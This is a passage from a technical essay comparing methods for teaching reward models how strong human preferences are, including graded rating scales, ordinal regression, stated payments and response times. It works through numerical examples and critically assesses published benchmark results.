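Llama 2's developers tried margin values of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest step to the weakest. For our pair the loss is −ln σ(1 − 3) = 2.13, and the gap has to reach 4 before the loss falls to 0.31. This margin term is different from the Bradley–Terry margin, which is the gap itself. The formula assumes that a significantly better answer should score at least 3 points higher and that every step is worth the same. It doesn't model how a rater chooses a step.

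Wang and colleagues object that this loss is heavy even though the reward model has ranked the pair correctly, and that it may push the model away from correct predictions. They multiply the loss instead:

loss = −m × ln σ(gap), with m = 3, 2 or 1.

Our pair now has a loss of 3 × 0.31 = 0.94. Tripling the loss is the same as showing the pair to the model three times, so one "significantly better" counts as much as three judgments of "slightly better". The weighting doesn't specify how large the score gap should be.

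Soft labels turn each step into a probability p that A is the better answer:

loss = −p × ln σ(gap) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−gap).

With typical values of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, our pair has a loss of 0.36. Each step on the scale stands for the share of people who would agree that the answer is better. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer that answer. They assume that raters' errors cancel out on average.

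*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises all these methods for relying on numbers that developers must pick by hand, and pick again whenever the steps change. It uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, which assumes that a rater perceives the score gap with some random noise and picks a step according to where the result falls among a set of boundaries. Training adjusts the boundaries along with the scores. Suppose the boundaries are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with matching ones on the other side of zero for raters who prefer B. If the gap is 1, the chance that a rater picks the top step, "significantly better", is σ(1 − 2.5), or 18.2 percent, and the loss when they do is −ln 0.182 = 1.70. For the top step, ordinal regression is therefore a margin term whose size the model learns. For the lower steps it also penalises a gap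 that is too wide, which a margin term never does.

The next table compares the losses. Its last two columns give the score gap that minimises the total loss if ten raters judge the same pair, nine choose A, one chooses B, and all ten pick the same step.

| Loss | Loss on our pair | Fitted gap if all say "significantly better" | Fitted gap if all say "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.31 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
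| Margin term | 2.13 | 5.08 | 3.10 |
| Scaled | 0.94 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Soft labels | 0.36 | 1.82 | 0.85 |
| Ordinal regression | 1.70 | 4.58 | 0.83 |

With the scaled loss, the gap is the log-odds of nine to one, however strong the raters say their preference is. The step they choose only affects how much this pair counts when the reward model can't fit every pair at once. In the other three methods, the strength ratings change the gap itself, so it no longer shows how often raters prefer A.

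The methods also require different kinds of ratings. If two answers differ only in a spelling mistake, nearly everyone would prefer the one without it, so a rater who follows Liu and colleagues' guideline should put that preference at the top of the scale. Under NVIDIA's instructions, a spelling mistake is a minor flaw, so the same preference belongs at the bottom. A developer who trains on soft labels with NVIDIA's data would treat a nearly unanimous preference as if a quarter of people disagreed.

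### Do the steps improve reward models?

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on separate helpfulness ratings and on comparisons of the same answers. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is roughly the percentage of pairs that a model ranks correctly. The right-hand column gives scores for models whose training started from the model trained on ratings.

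| Training method | Trained from scratch | Started from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | |
| Binary comparisons | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Comparisons with a margin term | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons with a scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss adds about one point, and the margin term adds little or nothing. The gain when training from scratch comes mostly from safety prompts and from pairs that set a good answer against a great one. On maths and coding, the binary model did better (97.9 against 96.0). Wang and colleagues chose each model's learning rate and stopping point by its RewardBench score, so differences this small are hard to trust.

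The difference disappeared in the finished chatbots. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train language models directly on the comparisons, with each of the three losses. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests where GPT-4 judges the answers, the binary version scored 52.8, the margin version 52.6 and the scaled version 52.9, each with an uncertainty of almost 3 points either way.

Liu and colleagues used a simulation to test how much finer steps help. For each pair of answers in a public dataset, they used a strong reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. They turned these probabilities into labels with two, three or five levels, and trained two small models on them. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

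| Labels | Llama (1 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding a tie option, and five levels are barely better than three. On new pairs from the training dataset, even the exact probabilities added only about half a point for Llama and less for Gemma. Labels from real raters might help even less, because the simulated labels are constructed to be right on average.

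Afsharrad and colleagues compared the losses on human labels. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two NVIDIA datasets and tested them on two similar benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, for a total of twelve comparisons. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Loss | Average on RewardBench | Average on RM-Bench | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin term | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
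| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Ordinal regression | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |

A variant of ordinal regression did best in the remaining comparison. The best version scored 1.7 points higher than the scaled loss on RewardBench and 1.0 higher than the margin term on RM-Bench. But each model was trained only once per setting, with the same random seed, and results seem to vary by more than these differences. When Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels, the RewardBench score was higher with all labels corrupted (84.6) than with 75 percent corrupted (80.8).

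They also compared ordinal regression with the plain binary loss on one model. Ordinal regression reduced errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282, a larger gain than Wang and colleagues found. They add that the remaining errors were 87 percent smaller, with the wrong answer scoring 0.5 points higher on average instead of 3.8. But the two models don't score on the same scale, because ordinal regression includes a penalty that keeps the boundaries, and with them the scores, from growing. A model whose scores all lie close together can't make large errors, so the 87 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how large the gaps are when the model is right.

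### Predicting the step itself

RewardBench and RM-Bench check only whether the better answer gets the higher score, so they don't test how well a reward model captures the strength of a preference. Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether their model could predict which of seven ratings, from "much worse" to "much better", raters had picked. On validation data from the HelpSteer3 dataset, it predicted the exact rating about 55 percent of the time and was within one step about 85 percent of the time.

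On 448 held-out pairs from the older HelpSteer2 dataset, the model was exactly right 29.7 percent of the time and within one step 72.5 percent of the time. In Wang and colleagues' data, 22 percent of pairs average out to a tie and another 33 percent to "slightly better" one way or the other. Always predicting a tie, without reading the answers, would therefore be exactly right about 22 percent of the time and within one step about 55 percent of the time. The model has learned something about strength, but much less than "85 percent within one step" suggests.

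Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted boundaries to reward models they had already trained with the other losses. The best of these was within one step on 48.7 percent of the held-out pairs. They conclude that a model has to learn boundaries and scores together. That may be so, but fitting boundaries afterward is a weak baseline, since it does worse than always predicting a tie.

### Strength or less noise?

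Graded labels may help mainly because weak preferences contain more mistakes. Suppose raters mark half the pairs in a dataset "slightly better" and choose the wrong answer in 30 percent of them, while they mark the other half "significantly better" and choose the wrong answer in only 5 percent. Under the binary loss, 17.5 percent of the weight is on wrong labels. This falls to 11.25 percent if strong pairs count three times as much, and to 5 percent if the developer discards the weak pairs. Having fewer wrong labels would improve the reward model even if the strength of preferences didn't matter in itself.

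Wang and colleagues suggest this as a side benefit of their scaled loss, and their data-cleaning results support it. When they put back the pairs on which raters disagreed widely, their best model scored one point lower on RewardBench, and using every judgment instead of the three most similar lowered the score by another 0.4. Removing doubtful labels improved the score about as much as using the steps of the rating scale did.

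*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the margin term because its benefit shrank as the developers collected more data. They also filtered out pairs with similar answers. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta reduced the four-step scale to a single step by merging "significantly better" with "better" and discarding the two weaker steps.

Liu and colleagues' theory explains why more data might make the steps redundant. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer A. A binary label will then be A 80 percent of the time, with a variance of 0.16. If raters can also declare a tie, the label might be A 60 percent of the time and a tie 40 percent of the time. If A counts as 1 and a tie as one half, the average is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, both kinds of label lead to the same reward model. The finer labels need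 fewer pairs to reach it. In this theory, using steps is a substitute for asking more people, and enough binary votes would reveal the same information about strength.

The theory fits soft labels best because it defines a step by how many people agree. If raters use the steps as NVIDIA instructs, no number of binary votes can replace those steps, because raters would reject the spelling mistake and the medical error equally often.

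Other work also bases the margin on something other than one person's strength of preference. Padmakumar and colleagues set it from an estimate of how much users would disagree about a pair, and found that the reward model's predictions matched the population's preferences better. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) replaces human labels with margins based on the reward model's own confidence, and reports better accuracy. If margins can help when nobody has rated how much better an answer is, an improvement from using them is not evidence that raters' steps measure strength of preference.

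Afsharrad and colleagues also tested corrupted labels. In one test they moved every label one step up or down at random, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse a preference. RewardBench accuracy was 84.6, against 84.3 with clean labels. When they replaced half the labels with random ones, which often reversed the preference, accuracy fell to 75.7. The direction of a label matters more to these benchmarks than its exact step. The first test doesn't show that strength is useless, since a pair labelled "much better" is still labelled at least "better" after the change.

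Discarding weak pairs removes the examples that teach a reward model about small differences. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, a 2026 paper, argues for keeping them. Liu and colleagues also argue for keeping ties. They fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and compared sets with and without ties. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, RewardBench accuracy rose from 76.6 to 76.7 percent for Llama and from 83.2 to 84.9 percent for Gemma. When half were ties, accuracy was slightly lower than with none. The ties were about as useful as the pairs they replaced, so a developer who drops them is probably wasting data.

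Down-weighting noisy pairs can also distort a measure of how much people care. Raters may disagree about a pair because the difference is trivial or because it is hard to judge. They may split over two birthday poems, and also over two plausible answers about a drug interaction. A developer who drops pairs on which raters disagree loses both, although a mistake about the drug interaction may do far more harm.

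### One scale for every prompt

Suppose the council asks each resident whether the night bus or no bus is better, and by how much. Ana says that the bus is "significantly better" and Ed that it is "slightly better". Bo, Cy and Di, who would each lose 2 units if the bus ran, could reasonably call no bus "better" or only "slightly better", depending on where they draw the line. The table shows the score gap that each loss function fits to the five answers, using the same numbers as before. The bus wins if the gap is positive.

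| Loss | Opponents say "better" | Opponents say "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Margin term | −1.44 | −0.59 |
| Scaled | −0.41 | +0.29 |
| Soft labels | −0.28 | −0.04 |
| Ordinal regression | −0.71 | +0.03 |

The bus wins only if the opponents choose the weaker word and the method is the scaled loss or ordinal regression. Ana's rating is at the top of the scale, so it doesn't show how much she gains, as was also true on the 7-point survey scale.

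Learning the boundaries doesn't solve this. Afsharrad and colleagues fit the same boundaries for every rater, so a cautious rater who never uses the top step looks like someone with milder preferences. Their test with shifted labels is meant to represent raters who consistently misjudge strength, but it moves each label up or down by a separate coin flip. A rater who always understates would be a harder case. Fitting separate boundaries for each rater would require many labels from each of them, and the developer would still have to assume something about whether cautious raters really care less.

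Grading helps with Whitfill and Slocum's example of two models, one with a medical correction worth 100 and the other with two improvements worth 0.2 each. If raters call the medical correction "significantly better" and the others "slightly better", the scaled loss gives the medical model 3 and the other model 2, so the medical model comes out ahead. If the other model had four small improvements, it would win by 4 to 3, although they would be worth only 0.8 in total. The scale lets one improvement count up to three times as much as another, but the medical correction is worth 500 times as much as each small improvement.

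Even that assumes raters judge every prompt by the same standard. They see one prompt at a time, and NVIDIA tells them to consider the kind of fault, not what is at stake. If a user asks for a rhyming birthday poem and only one answer rhymes, that answer is "much better" under the instructions because only it follows the request. An answer with the right drug dose is also "much better" than one with the wrong dose. The health company and the greeting-card company in the previous section wanted different models, but if both gave their raters these instructions, they would get the same labels on both prompts.

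## Money and response times as strength signals in AI training

To compare the value of a better answer about a drug dose with that of a better birthday poem, a developer needs raters to value both in the same unit. Whitfill and Slocum use dollar amounts, which have no upper limit, unlike a scale of labelled steps. Their raters choose the better of two answers and then state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one.

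### Training on payments

The binary loss always falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Whitfill and Slocum replace it with a regression loss:

loss = (gap − w)²,

where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, and w is the payment. If a rater would pay $3, the loss is 0 at a gap of 3 and rises to 4 at a gap of either 1 or 5. A gap can therefore be too wide as well as too narrow.

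When several raters price the same pair of answers, the gap that minimises the total loss is their average payment. Suppose nine of ten raters would pay $3 for answer A and one would pay $1 for answer B. The fitted gap is (27 − 1) ÷ 10 = 2.6. If the nine would pay $300 each, the gap rises to 269.9, while the binary loss gives 2.20 in both cases. Careless entries can also shift the average a lot. If nine raters enter $1 and the tenth enters $100, the gap is 10.9.

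The same loss works for DPO when the log ratio between the two answers, multiplied by DPO's constant, replaces the score gap. Earlier researchers also used this regression, but they took w from a reward model trained on binary comparisons.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with payments for every pair of answers, the regression always leads to the best available model, which they had shown binary data cannot guarantee. The proof assumes that a payment equals the difference in value between two answers. For this to hold, a dollar must be worth the same to a rater however much she has already spent, which is reasonable for sums of a few dollars. It is a bigger assumption when payments come from different people. The five residents' payments for the night bus average −$20 ÷ 5 = −$4, so the regression comes out against the bus, as the council did when it added up the dollars.

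Dividing each rater's payments by their standard deviation might correct this. If the residents' gains and losses vary equally widely across many issues, Ana's payments are small only because a dollar is worth more to her. The division then cancels that difference, and the bus wins.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that multiplying all the values by one constant leaves the preferred model unchanged, and they use this to justify dividing each rater's payments by that rater's standard deviation. But the proof doesn't cover using a different constant for each rater. Suppose one rater prices two medical pairs at $10 and $30, and another prices two poems at $1 and $3. Their standard deviations are $10 and $1, so after the division both raters' payments are 1 and 3, and the medical pairs count for no more than the poems. The harm is small if every rater gets a similar mix of prompts.

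### Twenty-five thousand prices from five raters

The CardinalPrefs dataset contains payments for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The prompts come from conversations on LM Arena's website and from a public dataset by the AI developer Anthropic. Whitfill and Slocum hired five raters, some undergraduates and some freelancers experienced in this work, for about $15 an hour. The raters reported that choosing an answer and adding a price took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing an answer.

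Only one rater priced each training pair. On a small separate set that several raters judged, they agreed about 67 percent of the time. If raters err independently and equally often, each therefore picks the better answer about 79 percent of the time. The raters also earned bonuses for agreeing with each other, which gave them a reason to guess what a typical rater would say.

The raters' prices were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. Raters could still distort the training by inflating some prices more than others, for example on topics that sound important.

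The rater also has to decide whose benefit she is pricing. She isn't the patient who will take the drug and may have no use for the answer herself, so the correct dose could be worth close to nothing to her. To produce the numbers a health company needs, she has to imagine what the answer is worth to the company or its users. Some raters priced improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. The dataset mixes both kinds of price, and raters have to make this decision with either one.

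Whitfill and Slocum give an example with a low price, 0.13, for a slightly more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family". Their example with a high price, 6.34, is for a full answer to a question about data structures, where the rejected answer was only "#NAME?". Spreadsheet programs display this text when they can't read a formula, so the original answer may have been lost when someone saved the file. The second example shows that raters pay more to avoid a useless answer, but any scale with labelled steps would have shown that preference too.

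### Do the payments disprove the Bradley–Terry model?

Whitfill and Slocum plot all the payments and find that they cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution, with fewer extreme values. This isn't evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, as they take it to be, because the model's logistic curve describes how judgments of a single pair vary, not how the gap in scores varies from pair to pair. The model can fit perfectly whether every pair has the same gap or a few pairs have huge gaps and many have tiny ones. Testing it requires repeated judgments of the same pairs, which the training data lack.

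Whitfill and Slocum compare how well two models predict payments on new pairs, one trained on payments and the other on binary choices. The model trained on payments has a mean squared error 55.92 percent lower. They conclude that payments contain information about the strength of preferences that the binary data lack.

Squared error depends on the scale of the scores, however, and binary training doesn't teach a model to express its scores in dollars. Suppose three pairs have payments of 1, 2 and 3, and a model gives them gaps of 3, 6 and 9. The gaps are exactly proportional to the payments, but the mean squared error is 18.7. A model that gave both answers in each pair the same score would have a lower error, 4.7.

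Whitfill and Slocum reduce this problem by rescaling the payments to have the same spread as a Bradley–Terry model's scores. The payment model still has an advantage, because regression predicts smaller gaps when the data are noisy. If the binary model's gaps were as large on average as the payments but unrelated to them, predicting a gap of zero every time would halve the error. Much of the 56 percent could therefore come from smaller predictions instead of better information about which pairs matter. As with the survey experiments on ratings and credits, a correlation would be a fairer measure.

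### Three experiments with payments

The most direct test is whether payments predict which of two models a rater prefers overall. The two models differed on only three prompts, so a rater could compare them as a whole. Raters chose the better answer on each prompt, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred. Training adjusted a single number, the weight on one model in a mixture of the two.

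With one choice per prompt, training on binary choices puts more weight on the model that wins two of the three prompts, while training on payments puts more weight on the model with the larger total payment.

Payments selected a model the rater preferred, or liked equally, in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for binary choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Payments met this standard in 44 of them and binary choices in 16, which implies that the rater was indifferent in 12. In the other 36, payments selected the preferred model 32 times and binary choices 4 times.

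Whitfill and Slocum's results are good evidence that stated payments reflect how raters trade off one prompt against another. But the same person gave the prices and the overall verdict, so a rater who remembered her prices may have added them up to reach the verdict. Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect if the pilot data are included in the analysis. A comparison with labelled steps would have shown whether raters need dollars or just some way to say "much better".

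In the second experiment, a reward model replaced human raters and scored pairs of answers from a large public dataset. Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with 7 billion parameters either on the exact score gaps or only on which answer scored higher (binary training), then graded the results with the same reward model. Training on the gaps improved the average score by 50 percent more than binary training did, and its advantage was largest on pairs with wide gaps. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than binary training did after 14,000.

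Whitfill and Slocum infer that payments would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. Their figures support this only down to a seventh as many, and only for labels without errors. The training labels in their experiment came from the same reward model that graded the result, whereas real raters disagree on which answer is better about a third of the time.

The remaining experiment used the real payments to train the same kind of model. For the first five rows of the table, Whitfill and Slocum checked how often the trained model gave the higher score to the answer raters preferred. They asked the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate how important each difference was and to judge whether it concerned substance or style.

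| Test | Binary choices | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum think training on payments gives up some accuracy on style to get the important pairs right. The differences are in the direction this predicts, but both models are poor. They barely beat the 50 percent expected from chance overall, and they do worse than chance on pairs that differ in substance. The style percentages match six and five correct answers out of nine, so the set of style pairs may be tiny.

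On Arena Hard, payments produced "almost 55%" more wins. With 500 requests, that is roughly 30 wins instead of 19, and the difference could be due to chance. The two models scored within half a point of each other on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning.

The results also depend heavily on DPO's constant, which controls how far the model can move from its starting point. At 0.1, the value used in the table, the two methods are half a point apart on all pairs. At 0.01, payments score 65 percent and binary choices 50. At 0.25, both score 34 percent, far worse than guessing. Whitfill and Slocum call their finding robust because payments never do worse than binary choices on the three measures they repeated. But changing the constant moved the payment model's accuracy by 31 points, more than changing the method ever did.

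### What hesitation might show

A rater's response time can be recorded without the extra effort that payments require. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when two options are nearly equal. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes this pattern as well documented in experiments and uses it to learn preferences from fewer comparisons.

Psychologists explain the pattern with the drift-diffusion model. While a person compares two answers, evidence for one or the other builds up as a running total that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the better answer at a speed v, which represents strength of preference, but it also jitters at random. When it reaches an upper or a lower boundary, she chooses the corresponding answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) puts the boundaries at +½ and −½. The probability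 that she chooses the better answer is then

p = σ(v),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with a margin of v. The average distance the total travels towards the better answer is ½ × p − ½ × (1 − p) = p − ½. Since speed is distance divided by time,

v = (p − ½) ÷ average response time.

The next table applies these formulas, assuming that one unit of time in the model lasts 40 seconds.

| Strength of preference (v) | Chooses the better answer | Average response time |
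|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 9.2 seconds |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.6 seconds |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3.9 seconds |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.0 seconds |
| 20 | 100% | 1.0 second |

As strength rises from 10 to 20, the choices hardly change but the response time halves. Response times are therefore most useful for strong preferences, whose strength is hard to estimate from choices alone. If residents' gains from the night bus equal v, Ana answers in about 2 seconds, Bo in 7.6 and Ed in 9.2. Ana would say yes ten times out of ten, and from those answers the harmonic method in the section on binary comparisons estimates a gain of only 2.93. The speed formula gives an average estimate of 10.4 from only five of her answers.

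These estimates work only if everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. Suppose Bo is more cautious, with boundaries at +1 and −1. He then takes about 19 seconds to decide, and a council that assumed the usual boundaries would estimate his loss at 1 instead of 2.

A rater's speed also depends on how easily she can see which answer is better. She may spot a spelling mistake in 2 seconds but need a minute to check a drug dose. If she nearly always gets both right, the formula makes her preference on spelling 30 times as strong as the one on the dose. The two preferences are equally strong by win rate, so response times are the worse measure in this case.

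### ResponseRank

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, propose a method that uses the order of response times and ignores their exact length. It works in three steps:

- Group the comparisons so that times within a group are comparable, for example by putting each rater's comparisons together.
- Rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, and add an artificial item with a gap of zero at the end.
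- Train the reward model so that its score gaps match this ranking.

The loss treats the ranking as a series of draws in which each comparison's chance of coming next is proportional to e^gap. Suppose a rater chose one answer in 2 seconds and another, on a different prompt, in 9 seconds. If the reward model gives the quick choice a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 1, the probability of the observed ranking is

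e² ÷ (e² + e + 1) × e ÷ (e + 1) = 0.486,

and the loss is −ln 0.486 = 0.72. If the gaps are the other way round, the loss rises to 1.53. The binary loss is 0.44 in both cases, because it takes no account of which gap is larger. The artificial item pushes every gap above zero, so the reward model also learns which answer the rater chose.

A ranking of comparisons by preference strength can place one about a drug dose above one about a poem, which ordinary comparisons never do. Like Gerasimou's pan balance, it shows which preference is stronger but not by how much. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that such rankings can be enough to recover a cardinal scale. For example, if A is preferred to B as strongly as B is preferred to C, B must be halfway between A and C. With enough items, midpoints like this determine the whole scale except for its zero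 and unit.

This result requires the ranking of response times to match the true ranking of gaps. Because the method groups comparisons by rater, it also never directly compares one person's strength of preference with another's. If each resident answers only the night-bus question, every group contains a single comparison, and Kaufmann and colleagues prove that their loss is then identical to the binary loss. The bus therefore loses with a fitted gap of −0.41, as before.

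### Measuring whether a model has learned strength

To check whether a reward model captures the strength of preferences, Kaufmann and colleagues compare the size of the true gap in value with the size of the predicted gap across many pairs of items. They call the correlation between the two the Pearson Distance Correlation. It is 1 if the predicted gaps are exactly proportional to the true ones and 0 if they are unrelated. Because it is a correlation, it avoids the problem with Whitfill and Slocum's squared error. But it ignores direction, so a reward model that always preferred the worse answer by the right amount would score 1. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy alongside it.

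The measure requires the true values, which are known only in simulations. For real data, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest using the scores of a Bradley–Terry model trained on a much larger dataset. This assumes that the model's score margins measure strength of preference, so a reward model that treated the spelling mistake and the medical error as equally serious would pass the test.

The simulations use five groups of comparisons that differ in response time. Each reward model trains on only 50 comparisons. The table shows the average distance correlation over 100 runs.

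| How the simulated raters behave | Binary loss | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without grouping | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and times without noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

ResponseRank beats the binary loss in all three cases. The gain is smallest in the drift-diffusion case, the one closest to how psychologists think people decide, where accuracy rises from 76.3 to 77.7 percent. Without grouping, or with uninformative response times, the method does worse than ignoring the times. The simulations assume that stronger preferences produce faster answers, so they can't show whether this holds for people who rate chatbot answers.

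Kaufmann and colleagues also trained simulated robots and a simulated car, using differences in the true reward as the signal of strength. ResponseRank usually led to better final performance than the binary loss, but with only five runs per setting, many of the differences were within the margin of error.

### Response times from real raters

To test ResponseRank on human judgments, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people compared pairs of chatbot answers. Four people judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear, and the dataset records how long each judgment took. The researchers trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on one randomly chosen judgment per pair, and repeated each experiment 30 times. They varied the signal that ResponseRank used to rank the comparisons, and tested the models on RewardBench and its successor,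 RewardBench 2.

| Signal of strength | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (binary loss) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Rater's own mark, slight or clear | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 80.0 | 55.6 |

On RewardBench 2, ranking by response time did about as well as ranking at random, and both did much worse than the binary loss. On new pairs from MultiPref itself, ranking by response time did better than the binary loss (72.4 percent against 70.9), but random order did about as well (72.2). The gain came from the form of the loss, which seems to prevent overfitting. Training the binary model for two passes through the data instead of three gave a larger gain (74.2).

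The recorded times are a poor measure of how long the raters took to decide, because they include the time spent marking the strength of the preference, rating the answers on several qualities and writing a justification. Times also rose with the length of the answers, with a typical correlation of 0.47 for an individual rater. Their correlation with agreement among raters was only −0.05 overall and −0.08 for a typical rater, though it should be strongly negative if quick decisions reflect strong preferences. Grouping by both rater and answer length gave −0.05.

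Kaufmann and colleagues think response times might work better if raters did nothing but choose. Fatigue, boredom and pay would still affect speed, and a rater who clicked through pairs without reading them would appear to have the strongest preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues mention such clicking as a possible reason why times did especially badly on MultiPref's own pairs when they compared raters' times without grouping. They also cite evidence that people sometimes take longer over options they value highly when the options conflict. And if raters learned that speed gives their judgments more weight, they could answer faster on purpose.

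### Agreement as a substitute for strength

Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. To calculate it, Kaufmann and colleagues count a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as ½, subtract the total for one answer from the total for the other, and divide by the number of raters. If three raters clearly prefer A and the fourth slightly prefers B, agreement is (3 − ½) ÷ 4 = 0.625. Counting a slight preference as ¼ or ¾ instead made little difference.

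With agreement as its signal, ResponseRank matched the binary loss's best score on RewardBench 2 with about 30 percent fewer pairs. But each of those pairs needed four judgments, compared with one for the binary model, so the developer would pay for more judgments. For a fairer comparison, Kaufmann and colleagues gave the binary model all four judgments as a soft label, the share of raters who prefer each answer. Its score fell by 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. This suggests that ranking comparisons by agreement makes better use of the same votes, although the team had used RewardBench 2 scores to adjust its training settings. The advantage also depends on clean data, since it disappeared when the team shuffled half of the agreement scores.

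Agreement doesn't measure how much people care, even when using it improves benchmark scores. If all four raters marked their preferences as clear, the pair with the spelling mistake and the pair with the dangerous medical advice would both score 1. Agreement can also be 0 both when people feel strongly on opposite sides and when nobody has a preference. Suppose Ana clearly prefers the night bus, Ed slightly prefers it, and Bo, Cy and Di slightly prefer no bus. The two sides total 1½ each, so agreement is 0. ResponseRank would rank the question at the bottom, with pairs on which nobody has a preference, although the residents have 17 units of wellbeing at stake.
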